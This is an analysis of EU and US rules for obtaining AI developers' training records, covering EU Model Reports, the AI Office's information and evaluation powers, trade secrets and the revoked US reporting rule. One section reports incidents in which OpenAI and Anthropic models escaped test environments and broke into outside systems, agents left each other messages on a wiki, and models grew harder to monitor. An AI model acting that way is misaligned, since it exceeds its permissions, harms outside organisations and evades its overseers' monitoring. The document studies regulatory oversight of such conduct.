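| 1 March, the next year | An updated Model Report, if this is still one of the developer's most capable models |

Pre-training ends on 10 April, nearly five months before the Model Report is due. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. If the developer delivers it on the last permitted day, officials will read it after the model is in use.

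Samwald and colleagues set out the requirements for the report in seven measures.

| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A high-level description of the architecture, capabilities, training method and data, and how these differ from the developer's other models |
| 7.2 | The reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold |
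| 7.3 | The results of the risk analysis and evaluations, with samples; the safety and security measures; plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 | Available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers |
| 7.5 | Information about material changes in the risk landscape, for example from new scaling laws |
| 7.6 | Updates when the case for the model's safety weakens, and generally every six months for the most capable models |
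| 7.7 | Delivery by the time of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them |

None of the seven measures requires a figure for compute, parameters or data. Measure 7.1 asks only for a "high-level" description, so a developer could say only that it had trained a larger model on more data than last time. This limits the value of Measure 7.7, which stops a developer from redacting a compute figure in the copy it gives the AI Office but doesn't require the developer to include one. The exception to the redaction rule covers any national security law that applies to the signatory, including the laws of countries outside the EU.

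The plans in Measure 7.3 look more informative about scaling. The developer describes the techniques and assets it intends to use in developing the model over the next six months, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in capability. "Assets" could include a new data centre or a larger supply of chips. However, this description is also high-level, and the Code treats information about future developments as subject to change. A plan for a run ten times larger might appear as "additional computational resources". Even so, an official who keeps successive reports can compare each plan with what the developer then released.

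Measure 7.3 also provides the only primary records that the AI Office receives without asking. For each relevant evaluation, the developer must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. These let officials judge whether the test was hard and the scoring fair, but they reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of its answers, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including a case. Officials would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and the developer must include any case that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it isn't in the random sample. No similar rule requires developers to send samples from the training records.

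The outside reports in Measure 7.4 have a different advantage, which is that someone other than the developer wrote them, but they too deal with the model's behaviour and security. An evaluator can test what a model does without learning how much compute was used to train it.

### What Measure 7.5 obtains about scaling laws

Measure 7.5 is the part of the Code that deals most directly with scaling. The developer must give the AI Office the information it needs to understand whether the model materially changes the risk landscape in ways that matter for managing risk. Samwald and colleagues give four examples: "a description of scaling laws that suggest novel ways of improving model capabilities"; new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capabilities; facts that bear on whether safeguards work, such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to follow; and techniques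 that make it easier to spread training over many sites.

The Code defines a scaling law as a systematic relationship between a model's performance and some variable in its development or use. The definition therefore covers the compute a model uses to answer a question as well as the compute used to train it. This helps because developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

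The example is worded much more narrowly than the definition. A "description" can be a single sentence. A developer might write that its model's programming scores rise predictably with the compute spent on reinforcement learning. That would be true whether ten times the compute raised the score by 20 points or by two. To tell which, an official would need the fitted formula and the results of the runs behind it, neither of which the example calls for.

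The scaling law must also suggest something novel. If a developer trains with ten times as much compute as before and finds that its old scaling law still holds, the finding suggests no new way of improving models. It would still help a regulator trying to anticipate the next generation, since the main uncertainty about a scaling law is whether it holds outside the range of the runs used to fit it.

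If a developer discovered that further pre-training hardly improves its models, that finding would seem to fall outside the example, because it suggests no way of improving capabilities. It would be relevant to how quickly risks are likely to grow and whether training compute is still a sensible basis for a legal threshold. It would also be commercially sensitive for a company raising money to build data centres.

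A regulator could reply that the four examples only illustrate a general duty, and that a plateau may itself be a material change in the risk landscape. This argument would be fairly strong if the developer responded to the plateau by moving most of its compute into another form of training. It would be weaker if the developer continued as before with smaller gains, since slower progress gives it little reason to change its risk management. The duty also concerns the effects of a particular model, so a result from small experiments that has not yet influenced a released model can probably wait.

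OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen faster since February 2026. If a new training method caused the change, Measure 7.5 probably required OpenAI, which has signed the Code, to describe the method in the report on the first model that used it. It would not have required OpenAI to include the loss figures that METR used to measure the change. OpenAI may have told the AI Office more than this, but Model Reports are confidential.

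There is a reasonable case for asking for so little. Results of scaling experiments are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a leak would help its competitors. A short description may be enough to alert officials to a development, after which they can ask for more. The Code also treats the information as urgent. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if it promptly sends an interim version containing the material under Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The description of training and the test samples can wait for the full report. The short description is therefore adequate only if someone at the AI Office recognises its importance and follows it up.

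The Framework contains a forecast that may prove more useful. Developers divide each risk they monitor into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that relies on a scaling law for the estimate would be expected to say so, although it may also draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. Officials can eventually test a dated forecast without further help from the developer, unlike a description of a scaling law. If a developer gives a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within a year and reaches it in three months, officials have a reason to ask what the developer knew when it made the forecast.

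### What the public sees

All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the template for this summary as mandatory, unlike the voluntary Code. The summary is mainly meant to show people, including copyright holders, what kinds of material went into a model. The template distinguishes, for example, between public data sets, private data sets obtained from others, material collected from the web, data from users and synthetic data. The Act does not require developers to publish their training compute.

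Measure 10.2 of the Code also requires developers to publish summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, but only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The summary of a Model Report has to include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safety and security measures, but it can leave out the plans for the next six months and the description of scaling laws. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report if the model qualifies under the Code as at least as safe as a suitable reference model.

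Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to consider publishing parts of the Model Documentation Form as well. If a developer published its entries for compute, parameters and data, outsiders could run the same consistency checks as the AI Office. Under the Code, publication is the developer's choice.

### Who is exempt

**Open models.** Developers of open models do not have to prepare documentation for officials or downstream developers, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption applies only if the developer releases the model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters, architecture and information about its use. This leaves a gap in the record of compute, because anyone can count an open model's parameters but can't tell from the published files how many tokens it was trained on. The developer of an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP,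 just under the EU threshold, does not have to document that figure for officials, although the developer still has to work out whether the model will pass the threshold. Developers of open models must still publish the summary of training data, because releasing a model does not reveal what was in its data.

A small or medium-sized company, or one slightly larger (a "small mid-cap" in EU terms), may provide less detail in a Model Report where its size and capacity require this. The Model Documentation Form has no such exception, so a small developer must report its training compute to two significant figures, the same precision required of Google.

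Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The Commission counts all versions from one pre-training run as the same model, so the extra time can also apply to later versions. For example, a developer that released a model in early 2025 and kept improving it without a new pre-training run could have released a version in late 2026 before completing its documentation.

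The Act does not cover models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it generally does not apply to research and development until a model is placed on the market. But the European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service offered to others in the EU, or if it affects people's rights there. This leaves the status of a large parent model unclear when a developer uses it only to train smaller ones by distillation. The Commission could argue that the parent is essential to the products based on the smaller models. The developer could answer that the parent is used only before the product exists, and that customers never use it.

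### Who has signed the Code

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, the Commission announced that 26 companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). The Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, but by September its list in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was down to 21. Eight names had been removed and one added, without explanation. None of the eight is a well-known developer of large models.

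| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and others |

xAI's partial signature has an odd effect. The company has committed itself to the Model Report, with its general description of training, but not to the Model Documentation Form, with its precise figures. It must still document its compute under Article 53, and it has to show the Commission that its own method of doing so is adequate. An official who requests the file should not assume that it will have the form's fields or its significant figures.

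Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. In 2026 Meta did sign a separate code, which covers the marking of AI-generated content and not training records. The European Commission names Meta among that code's prominent signatories.

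A developer that does not sign the Code must still notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, because Article 52 of the Act requires it. The Commission also provides for these developers to report how they intend to comply. Officials can compare signatories' records more easily because signatories record the same items in the same units, while other developers may each define their figures differently.

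The signatures fill some of the gaps in voluntary disclosure. Amazon, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, which scored zero for information about their models in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, have all committed to the form. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have not, but they had published the size of their flagship models and training data. The AI Office can therefore request standard figures from many of the companies whose models outsiders know least about.

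### What changed in 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI left these duties almost untouched. In the chapter of the AI Act on general-purpose models, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended only the paragraph on assessing codes of practice. The amendment removed the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity throughout the EU, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect and formal approval was not strictly necessary. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, and developers can still rely on one that passes. The Omnibus also provides for a simplified form that small companies can use to document high-risk AI systems, such as certain recruitment tools, but this form does not replace the documentation for general-purpose models.

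The Commission has two other powers that matter more for training records. It can set methods for measuring compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable", and it can amend Annex XI as the technology develops. It does not appear to have used either power yet. With the first, it could require developers to calculate compute in two ways and report both results. With the second, it could probably require them to report active parameters or a breakdown of compute by training stage, whether or not they have signed the Code. The Commission could make either change without reopening the Act, but the European Parliament or the Council would have three months to block it.

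## How the EU AI Office can demand records and inspect models

The AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Four articles of the AI Act set out these powers: *Article 91* on requests for information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. The European Commission publishes the Act online with the 2026 amendments. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the procedural rules.

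### The steps and their legal tests

| Step | Legal test | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | None. The AI Office may start one before it makes a formal request. | Whatever the developer volunteers |
| Request for information (Article 91) | The request covers documentation required by the Act, or other information necessary to assess compliance. | Documents and other information |
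| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information from Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or the office is investigating systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. | Access to the model, including source code |
| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate. An order to reduce a risk also requires an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. | Corrected documentation, safety measures, restriction or recall of the model |
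| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to reply. | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can skip the dialogue. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model without first requesting information if it is investigating a risk rather than checking compliance.

If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk during a dialogue with the Commission, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

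In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping the model off the market. It can do this if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

### Do the powers reach training records?

Article 91 covers the documentation that developers must already have, and also "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This wording does not exclude primary records such as job logs and loss curves. Because the request must serve to assess compliance, the AI Office has to connect each record to a duty under the Act. The table gives one reading of how easily it could do so, but no court has ruled on the point.

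| Record | Duty that could justify the request | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Job log | To document training compute, and to notify the Commission of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Strong |
| Run plan | To notify within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold | Strong, because the plan shows what the developer expected and when |
| Small test runs | To support a claim that a model poses no systemic risk, or a forecast of its capabilities | Strong if the developer relied on the runs, weak otherwise |
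| Loss curve | To assess and reduce systemic risks | Weaker, because no duty mentions loss |

If a developer's file gives a training compute of 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer has not notified the Commission, the true figure could still be above the threshold, given the permitted margin of 30%. The developer might argue that its written calculation is enough, so the log is not "necessary". An official could answer that the calculation depends on the number of chip-hours, which only the log can confirm. The official would probably win, but would be wise to ask for the calculation first and for the log if a specific doubt remains.

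Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* supports a broad reading of the Office's powers. It treats reliable information about how models were trained as essential for assessing the compliance of general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk.

The Commission can also use Article 91 to request information on behalf of the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, if the panel makes a substantiated request and needs the information for its tasks. One of those tasks is to advise on which models pose systemic risk. A panel studying whether 10^25 FLOP is still the right threshold might therefore be able to justify a request for compute figures from many developers, while an official investigating a single model could not.

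Article 92 is less useful for obtaining training records because it gives access to the model. The implementing rules list interfaces, source code, parameters, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. They do not mention training logs. For the example model from the earlier sections, an official with access to the parameters could confirm that the model has 120 billion parameters, but not that the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. If the developer had used 10 trillion tokens, the training compute would be 0.72 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.08 × 10^25, and the model would be below the threshold. Source code might help if it included the training program, although engineers can run the same program with different settings.

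The list is not exhaustive, and access may extend to "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Some employees can open the job logs, so the Commission could argue that its evaluators should have the same access. The developer could reply that the rules cover access to the elements of the model and that a record of past chip activity is not one of them, so Article 91 is the safer basis for requesting a log.

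The implementing rules also cover information that developers share in real time, and the Commission sets the method and duration. In principle, this could include the loss from a training run in progress. The rules do not specify the kinds of information, and the Commission would still need a legal basis for the request.

Officials cannot use either article to obtain a record that no longer exists. The Code of Practice does not require signatories to keep job logs, and a developer that deleted a log before any request arrived has probably not violated the request. Both articles apply only to the developer, so an official can ask the developer for its cloud invoices but cannot use these articles to make the cloud company produce its own copies.

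None of the four articles lets officials search a company's premises, as they can in EU competition cases. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, although Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interviews. An official who suspects a log is incomplete therefore has few ways to find the missing entries without the developer's cooperation.

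### Penalties for refusing or misleading

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, for ignoring a request for information, for answering it incorrectly, incompletely or misleadingly, for refusing access to a model, or for failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with an annual turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, which is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A company's lawyers can answer a request on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

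A developer can therefore be punished for giving a false compute figure, either in its documentation or in a reply to the AI Office. Near the threshold, it may be difficult to prove the figure was false, because the developer can say it made an honest estimate within the permitted margin. The Commission would need the run plan, the log or a witness to show otherwise.

The Commission can also take the milder step of requiring a developer to fix its documentation under Article 93, which would include correcting a compute figure or adding a missing explanation of how the developer calculated it.

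Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each formal step in the investigation, including a request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court.

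### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

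In EU competition law, a company may leave a "simple" request unanswered without a fine, although it may not answer falsely. Article 91 has no separate category for such requests, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes a similar approach. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not replying. The text of the Act would allow a stricter approach, and Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that refusing a request was in itself enough for a fine.

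The Commission has not named the companies that received its information requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 in the United States, Europe and Asia. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed the requests to Euractiv on 26 August and said that some had gone to developers of the most advanced models. Other developers of such models received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A Commission spokesman later described two sets of questions (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

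| Subject | Recipients | What the Commission asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models | Protection against theft of the model, by people or by AI; access for outside evaluators; responses to outside safety recommendations; monitoring of use after release |
| Copyright and transparency | More than 30 companies, according to Euractiv | Compliance with copyright rules, including by developers that had not published a summary of their training data |

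None of the public accounts mentions compute, job logs, loss curves or test runs. The requests are confidential, so compute may have come up. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expected developers to have checked whether their models met the criteria for a general-purpose or systemic-risk model. A developer can hardly show this without a compute figure, but there is no sign that the office asked for the records behind such a figure.

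The known questions mostly call for a company to describe its own practices, so the replies will largely be summaries. This is a sensible way to begin, because anyone can see when a developer has not published its training-data summary, whereas a dispute over compute would require technical work the office had hardly had time to do.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the limits of the Act

OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that officials were in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before the powers took effect. In September the Commission would not say whether either company had received one of the August requests.

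Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that by 12 October the EU AI Office was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the case as the first test of the rules. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations without permission. The AI Office sent formal requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

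*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor. This last question comes closest to training, because a change in training methods could be the cause, and a full answer might explain something about how the developer trained the model.

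On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open later that month.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Commission maintains that the Act is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of fines or bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). But the Act generally does not apply to research and development until a developer places a model on the market, and these models escaped during tests.

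The strength of the Commission's case depends largely on which models were involved. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If a model was already on sale in the EU, its developer had a continuing duty to manage its risks, and it would be odd if that duty stopped whenever the developer tested the model. The case is weaker for a model that the developer had never released. The Commission could still argue that an unreleased version may share the legal status of a released one, because it treats all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model. That argument fails if the unreleased model came from a new run.

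OpenAI has filed at least one incident report with the Commission, about agents that used an Austrian wiki to leave each other messages. This suggests that the company takes the reporting duty seriously, though it may have reported as a precaution without accepting that the law requires it.

If the Act does not apply to a model still in development, the AI Office will usually have no compliance question to justify asking for its training logs, and may have to wait until release. The duty to notify is a likely exception, since it can arise before training has finished. An official could argue that the run plan and early logs are necessary to check whether a developer notified on time.

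### Staff and tools

Stan reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Fortune wrote a few days later that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and the two figures may overlap. The evaluation unit has about one person for each of the more than 30 companies in the first round of requests. That may be enough to read written replies, but reconstructing the compute of a large training run from its logs takes people who know how such runs work, and developers pay them very well.

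The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. It can also use outside experts, chosen from the scientific panel or through a public call. The implementing rules require the Commission to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may exclude some of the people with the most recent experience of large training runs.

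The scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it believes a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert about a model's compute could be valuable where the developer has not notified the Commission, but the panel would usually have to base it on rough outside estimates.

A whistleblower could give the AI Office more useful information. An engineer, for example, may know that a training run produced two logs and that the developer handed over only one, which an official needs to know before drafting a request. The AI Office has opened separate channels for people inside companies, for complaints, and for businesses that build on other companies' models. However, many of the engineers who carry out large training runs work outside the EU, where EU legal protection for whistleblowers may not help them.

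The office is also considering longer access for outside evaluators. On 27 November it published the European Commission's *Call for participants* for an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, independent evaluators receive employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The topics include access to training data and to models that the developer uses only internally, and advance notice of new training methods. Compute records are not on the list, but the office describes the list as incomplete and invites other proposals.

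An evaluator who spent months inside a company could see which records it keeps, so the company would find it much harder to satisfy them with a selected extract. But the evaluator might come to depend on the company's goodwill. At an earlier workshop, in July 2026, experts from 19 organisations discussed a system, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their managerial and financial independence from developers. The office is still developing that system, and embedded evaluation is so far only a proposal.

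In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Articles 91 and 92 already provide most of the legal authority for this, so the EU mainly lacks people and methods.

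### Trade secrets

Developers have good commercial reasons to resist requests for primary records. A job log shows how many chips a company has and how well it uses them. Records of small test runs are even more sensitive because they show which training settings worked.

Article 78 of the Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. The exceptions come from the EU's directive on trade secrets and include disclosures that expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The duty falls on the officials who receive the information, and it does not entitle a developer to withhold a log from the AI Office because the log is secret.

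*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) finds a model for this arrangement in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case about automated credit checks. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the other side may see. If the same rule applied to training records, the AI Office would see the whole log even if the public saw none of it.

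Secrecy claims can still slow an investigation, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists them among the problems of enforcing the Act. The implementing rules discourage exaggerated claims in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can require a company to justify its claim for each document and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company fails, the Commission may treat the document as not secret.

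Developers still have some grounds for concern. A company facing a fine can have named outside lawyers and technical experts read the Commission's file, which may include confidential documents from other companies. These advisers must not share what they read with their client, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document from them. During an evaluation, the Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and training its model to answer them, but it also makes it harder for the developer to tell whether someone has copied its model.

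Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. An AI Office official who requests a loss curve to answer a question about one model may therefore be unable to keep it for comparison with the developer's next model.

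## United States federal reporting, from the 2023 order to the 2026 accord

No US federal law requires AI developers to report on their training runs. The government came close to imposing a standing duty to report between October 2023 and January 2025, under an executive order that President Biden signed and President Trump revoked. With the Commerce Department's proposal under that order, officials would have learned of the largest training runs before they began. The proposal relied on broader inspection powers than the EU AI Office has. Under a voluntary accord in place since September 2026, six companies promise to monitor their own models and hire auditors.

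### The order and the survey

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. The order defined these as general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model that met this definition still counted if its developer added safeguards.

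The Commerce Department's summary of section 4.2 in the Federal Register lists what these companies had to provide:

- their ongoing and planned training activities, and how they protected the training process against interference
- who owned and held the trained parameters, and how they protected them against theft
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done in response
- other information about safety, reliability or national security.

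The companies had to provide "information, reports, or records" on these subjects, so the department could have asked for job logs as well as written answers. Anyone with a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

The department began with a mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS appears not to have published the questions, the answers or the names of the companies.

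The order called for information on an ongoing basis, which a single survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting permanent. Companies that had completed the survey would have reported only what had changed since then.

BIS expected the proposed rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. The threshold of 10^26 operations was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use, so the rule would mostly apply to future models. BIS estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, or about two months of one person's time per company if 15 were covered.

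### Notice before the run

Under the proposal, a company would have emailed BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or planned to start one within six months. BIS would then have sent the company questions. For example, a developer planning to start such a run on 1 September 2025 could have received questions from BIS on 1 May.

| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
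| 15 April | The developer notifies BIS of the planned run |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | Last day to answer (30 days) |
| 5 June | BIS tells the developer that its answers are incomplete |
| 19 June | Last day to send a corrected version (14 days) |
| 24 June | BIS asks the developer to clarify a point |
| 1 July | Last day to clarify it (seven days, unless BIS grants an extension) |
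| 1 September | The run begins |

BIS would have followed up every notice with questions, and the company would have had to answer all of them. Officials would then have had two months to study the answers before training started. An EU notification can also arrive before a run, but if the AI Office wants more information than the notification contains, it must justify and draft a separate request.

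The quarterly calendar was less suited to sudden decisions. A developer with 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 37 days. If it decided on 20 July to start on 1 August, it would finish on 7 September, but its next notice would not be due until 15 October. Developers usually plan runs of this size well ahead, so this delay would have mattered mainly when a company changed its plans.

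For seven quarters after filing a report, a company with nothing further to report had to confirm this in writing each quarter. Hiding a new run during that time would have required a false statement, which is riskier than staying silent. A company that had never reported had no such duty, so BIS would still have needed another way to find developers that ignored the rule from the start.

The rule would have applied to US companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would not have covered a Chinese company training a model in China.

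### Computing clusters

The proposal also required notice from anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster. A cluster qualified if its machines were connected, directly or through one another, by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, and if their combined peak speed for AI training exceeded 10^20 operations per second, not counting the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

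For H100s working with 16-bit numbers, the threshold corresponds to:

10^20 ÷ (989 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 chips

Peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit numbers, so about 51,000 chips would reach the threshold. The proposal did not specify a number format, so a company with 70,000 chips could have disagreed with BIS about whether its cluster was above the threshold.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. BIS would therefore have had a list of the US sites where a company could complete a reportable run in about a month.

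Such a list would have helped officials check the reports on training. A cluster at the threshold can perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter. If a developer had one to itself and reported no large run, an official would have had grounds beyond suspicion to ask what the chips were doing. The developer might have had a good answer, since the same chips can serve customers or carry out many smaller runs.

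If the developer rented its chips, the cloud company that owned them could have reported the cluster. Officials would then have had independent statements from the developer and the cloud company. The proposal did not expressly require the cloud company to name its customers, so BIS would have had to ask for their names.

The network condition left a gap, because two sites with 60,000 H100s each, connected by a slower link, would both have been below the threshold if BIS measured computing power at 16-bit precision. Training across slow connections is difficult, but the EU's Code of Practice already anticipates it. The developer would still have had to report the training run itself.

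### The Defense Production Act

The legal basis for this reporting was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which empowers the president to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Its powers to obtain information go considerably further than those in Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act.

| Power | Defense Production Act | Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents from a developer | Yes | Yes |
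| Require a company to keep particular records | Yes | No, although other articles require documentation |
| Inspect premises | Yes | No |
| Take sworn testimony | Yes | No |
| Demand records from cloud companies and chip sellers | Yes, because the power covers "any person" | No |
| Examine the model | Not mentioned, although the power to inspect "property" might cover it | Yes |

The Commerce Department's power over record-keeping may be the most useful one for an auditor, because EU rules do not stop developers from deleting job logs. The department could have ordered developers to keep the logs, then visited the data centre if one looked wrong.

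The department's rule relied on written questions and included no inspections or duty to keep logs. The act's wider powers would have served mainly as a threat, since a company that answered evasively could expect a subpoena. The act also makes it a crime to wilfully withhold information required under these powers, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the risk of prison might deter an executive.

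The act concerns defence, which limited what officials could ask. The department argued that makers of weapons, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI models, so the government needed to know how many companies could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable and safe from theft or sabotage. This reasoning supports questions about security and testing quite well. It gives weaker support to other questions, such as whether scaling laws point to risks for the general public, and a company might have challenged such a question in court.

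The act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of an industry's capabilities, whereas EU law makes it hard to request figures from many developers at once. US officials could therefore have compared compute figures from every large developer to see how fast training was growing.

The public would have learned little from the replies, because the Defense Production Act prohibits publishing them unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. BIS described the information as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

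### What the proposal left open

The quarterly notice would have identified a planned run above 10^26 operations, but the proposal did not require the company to state how far above. BIS did not publish the questions that would have determined what else companies had to report. It listed only their subjects, the same four as in the order.

None of those subjects includes training data, utilisation, loss, small test runs or scaling laws. BIS could still have asked about any of these, because the list was not exhaustive and the order covered all activities related to training. An official could have tested a scaling law by asking for the run plan, with its forecast of the final loss, and in a later quarter for the loss the developer obtained. But an official could equally have asked for a paragraph on the purpose of the run.

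Leaving the questions open would have let BIS ask about a new training method in the next quarter, without going through the long process of amending a rule. But companies would not have known which records to keep, and could have deleted a log before BIS asked for it. Figures from different companies might also have been hard to compare. The Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice is less flexible, but its fields have fixed units, and developers know the fields before they start training.

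### Revocation

The public comment period on the proposal ended on 11 October 2024. BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and it does not appear to have issued one since. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

The administration turned to other matters. It issued three further orders with its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes orders on ideological neutrality in the language models that agencies buy, faster construction of data centres, and exports of American AI technology.

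The department does not seem to have said whether it kept, used or discarded the answers to the 2024 survey. The Defense Production Act, not the order, makes the answers confidential, so revoking the order should not have made them public. If BIS kept them, it has a record of the industry's plans in early 2024 but nothing to compare it with, because the quarterly reports never began.

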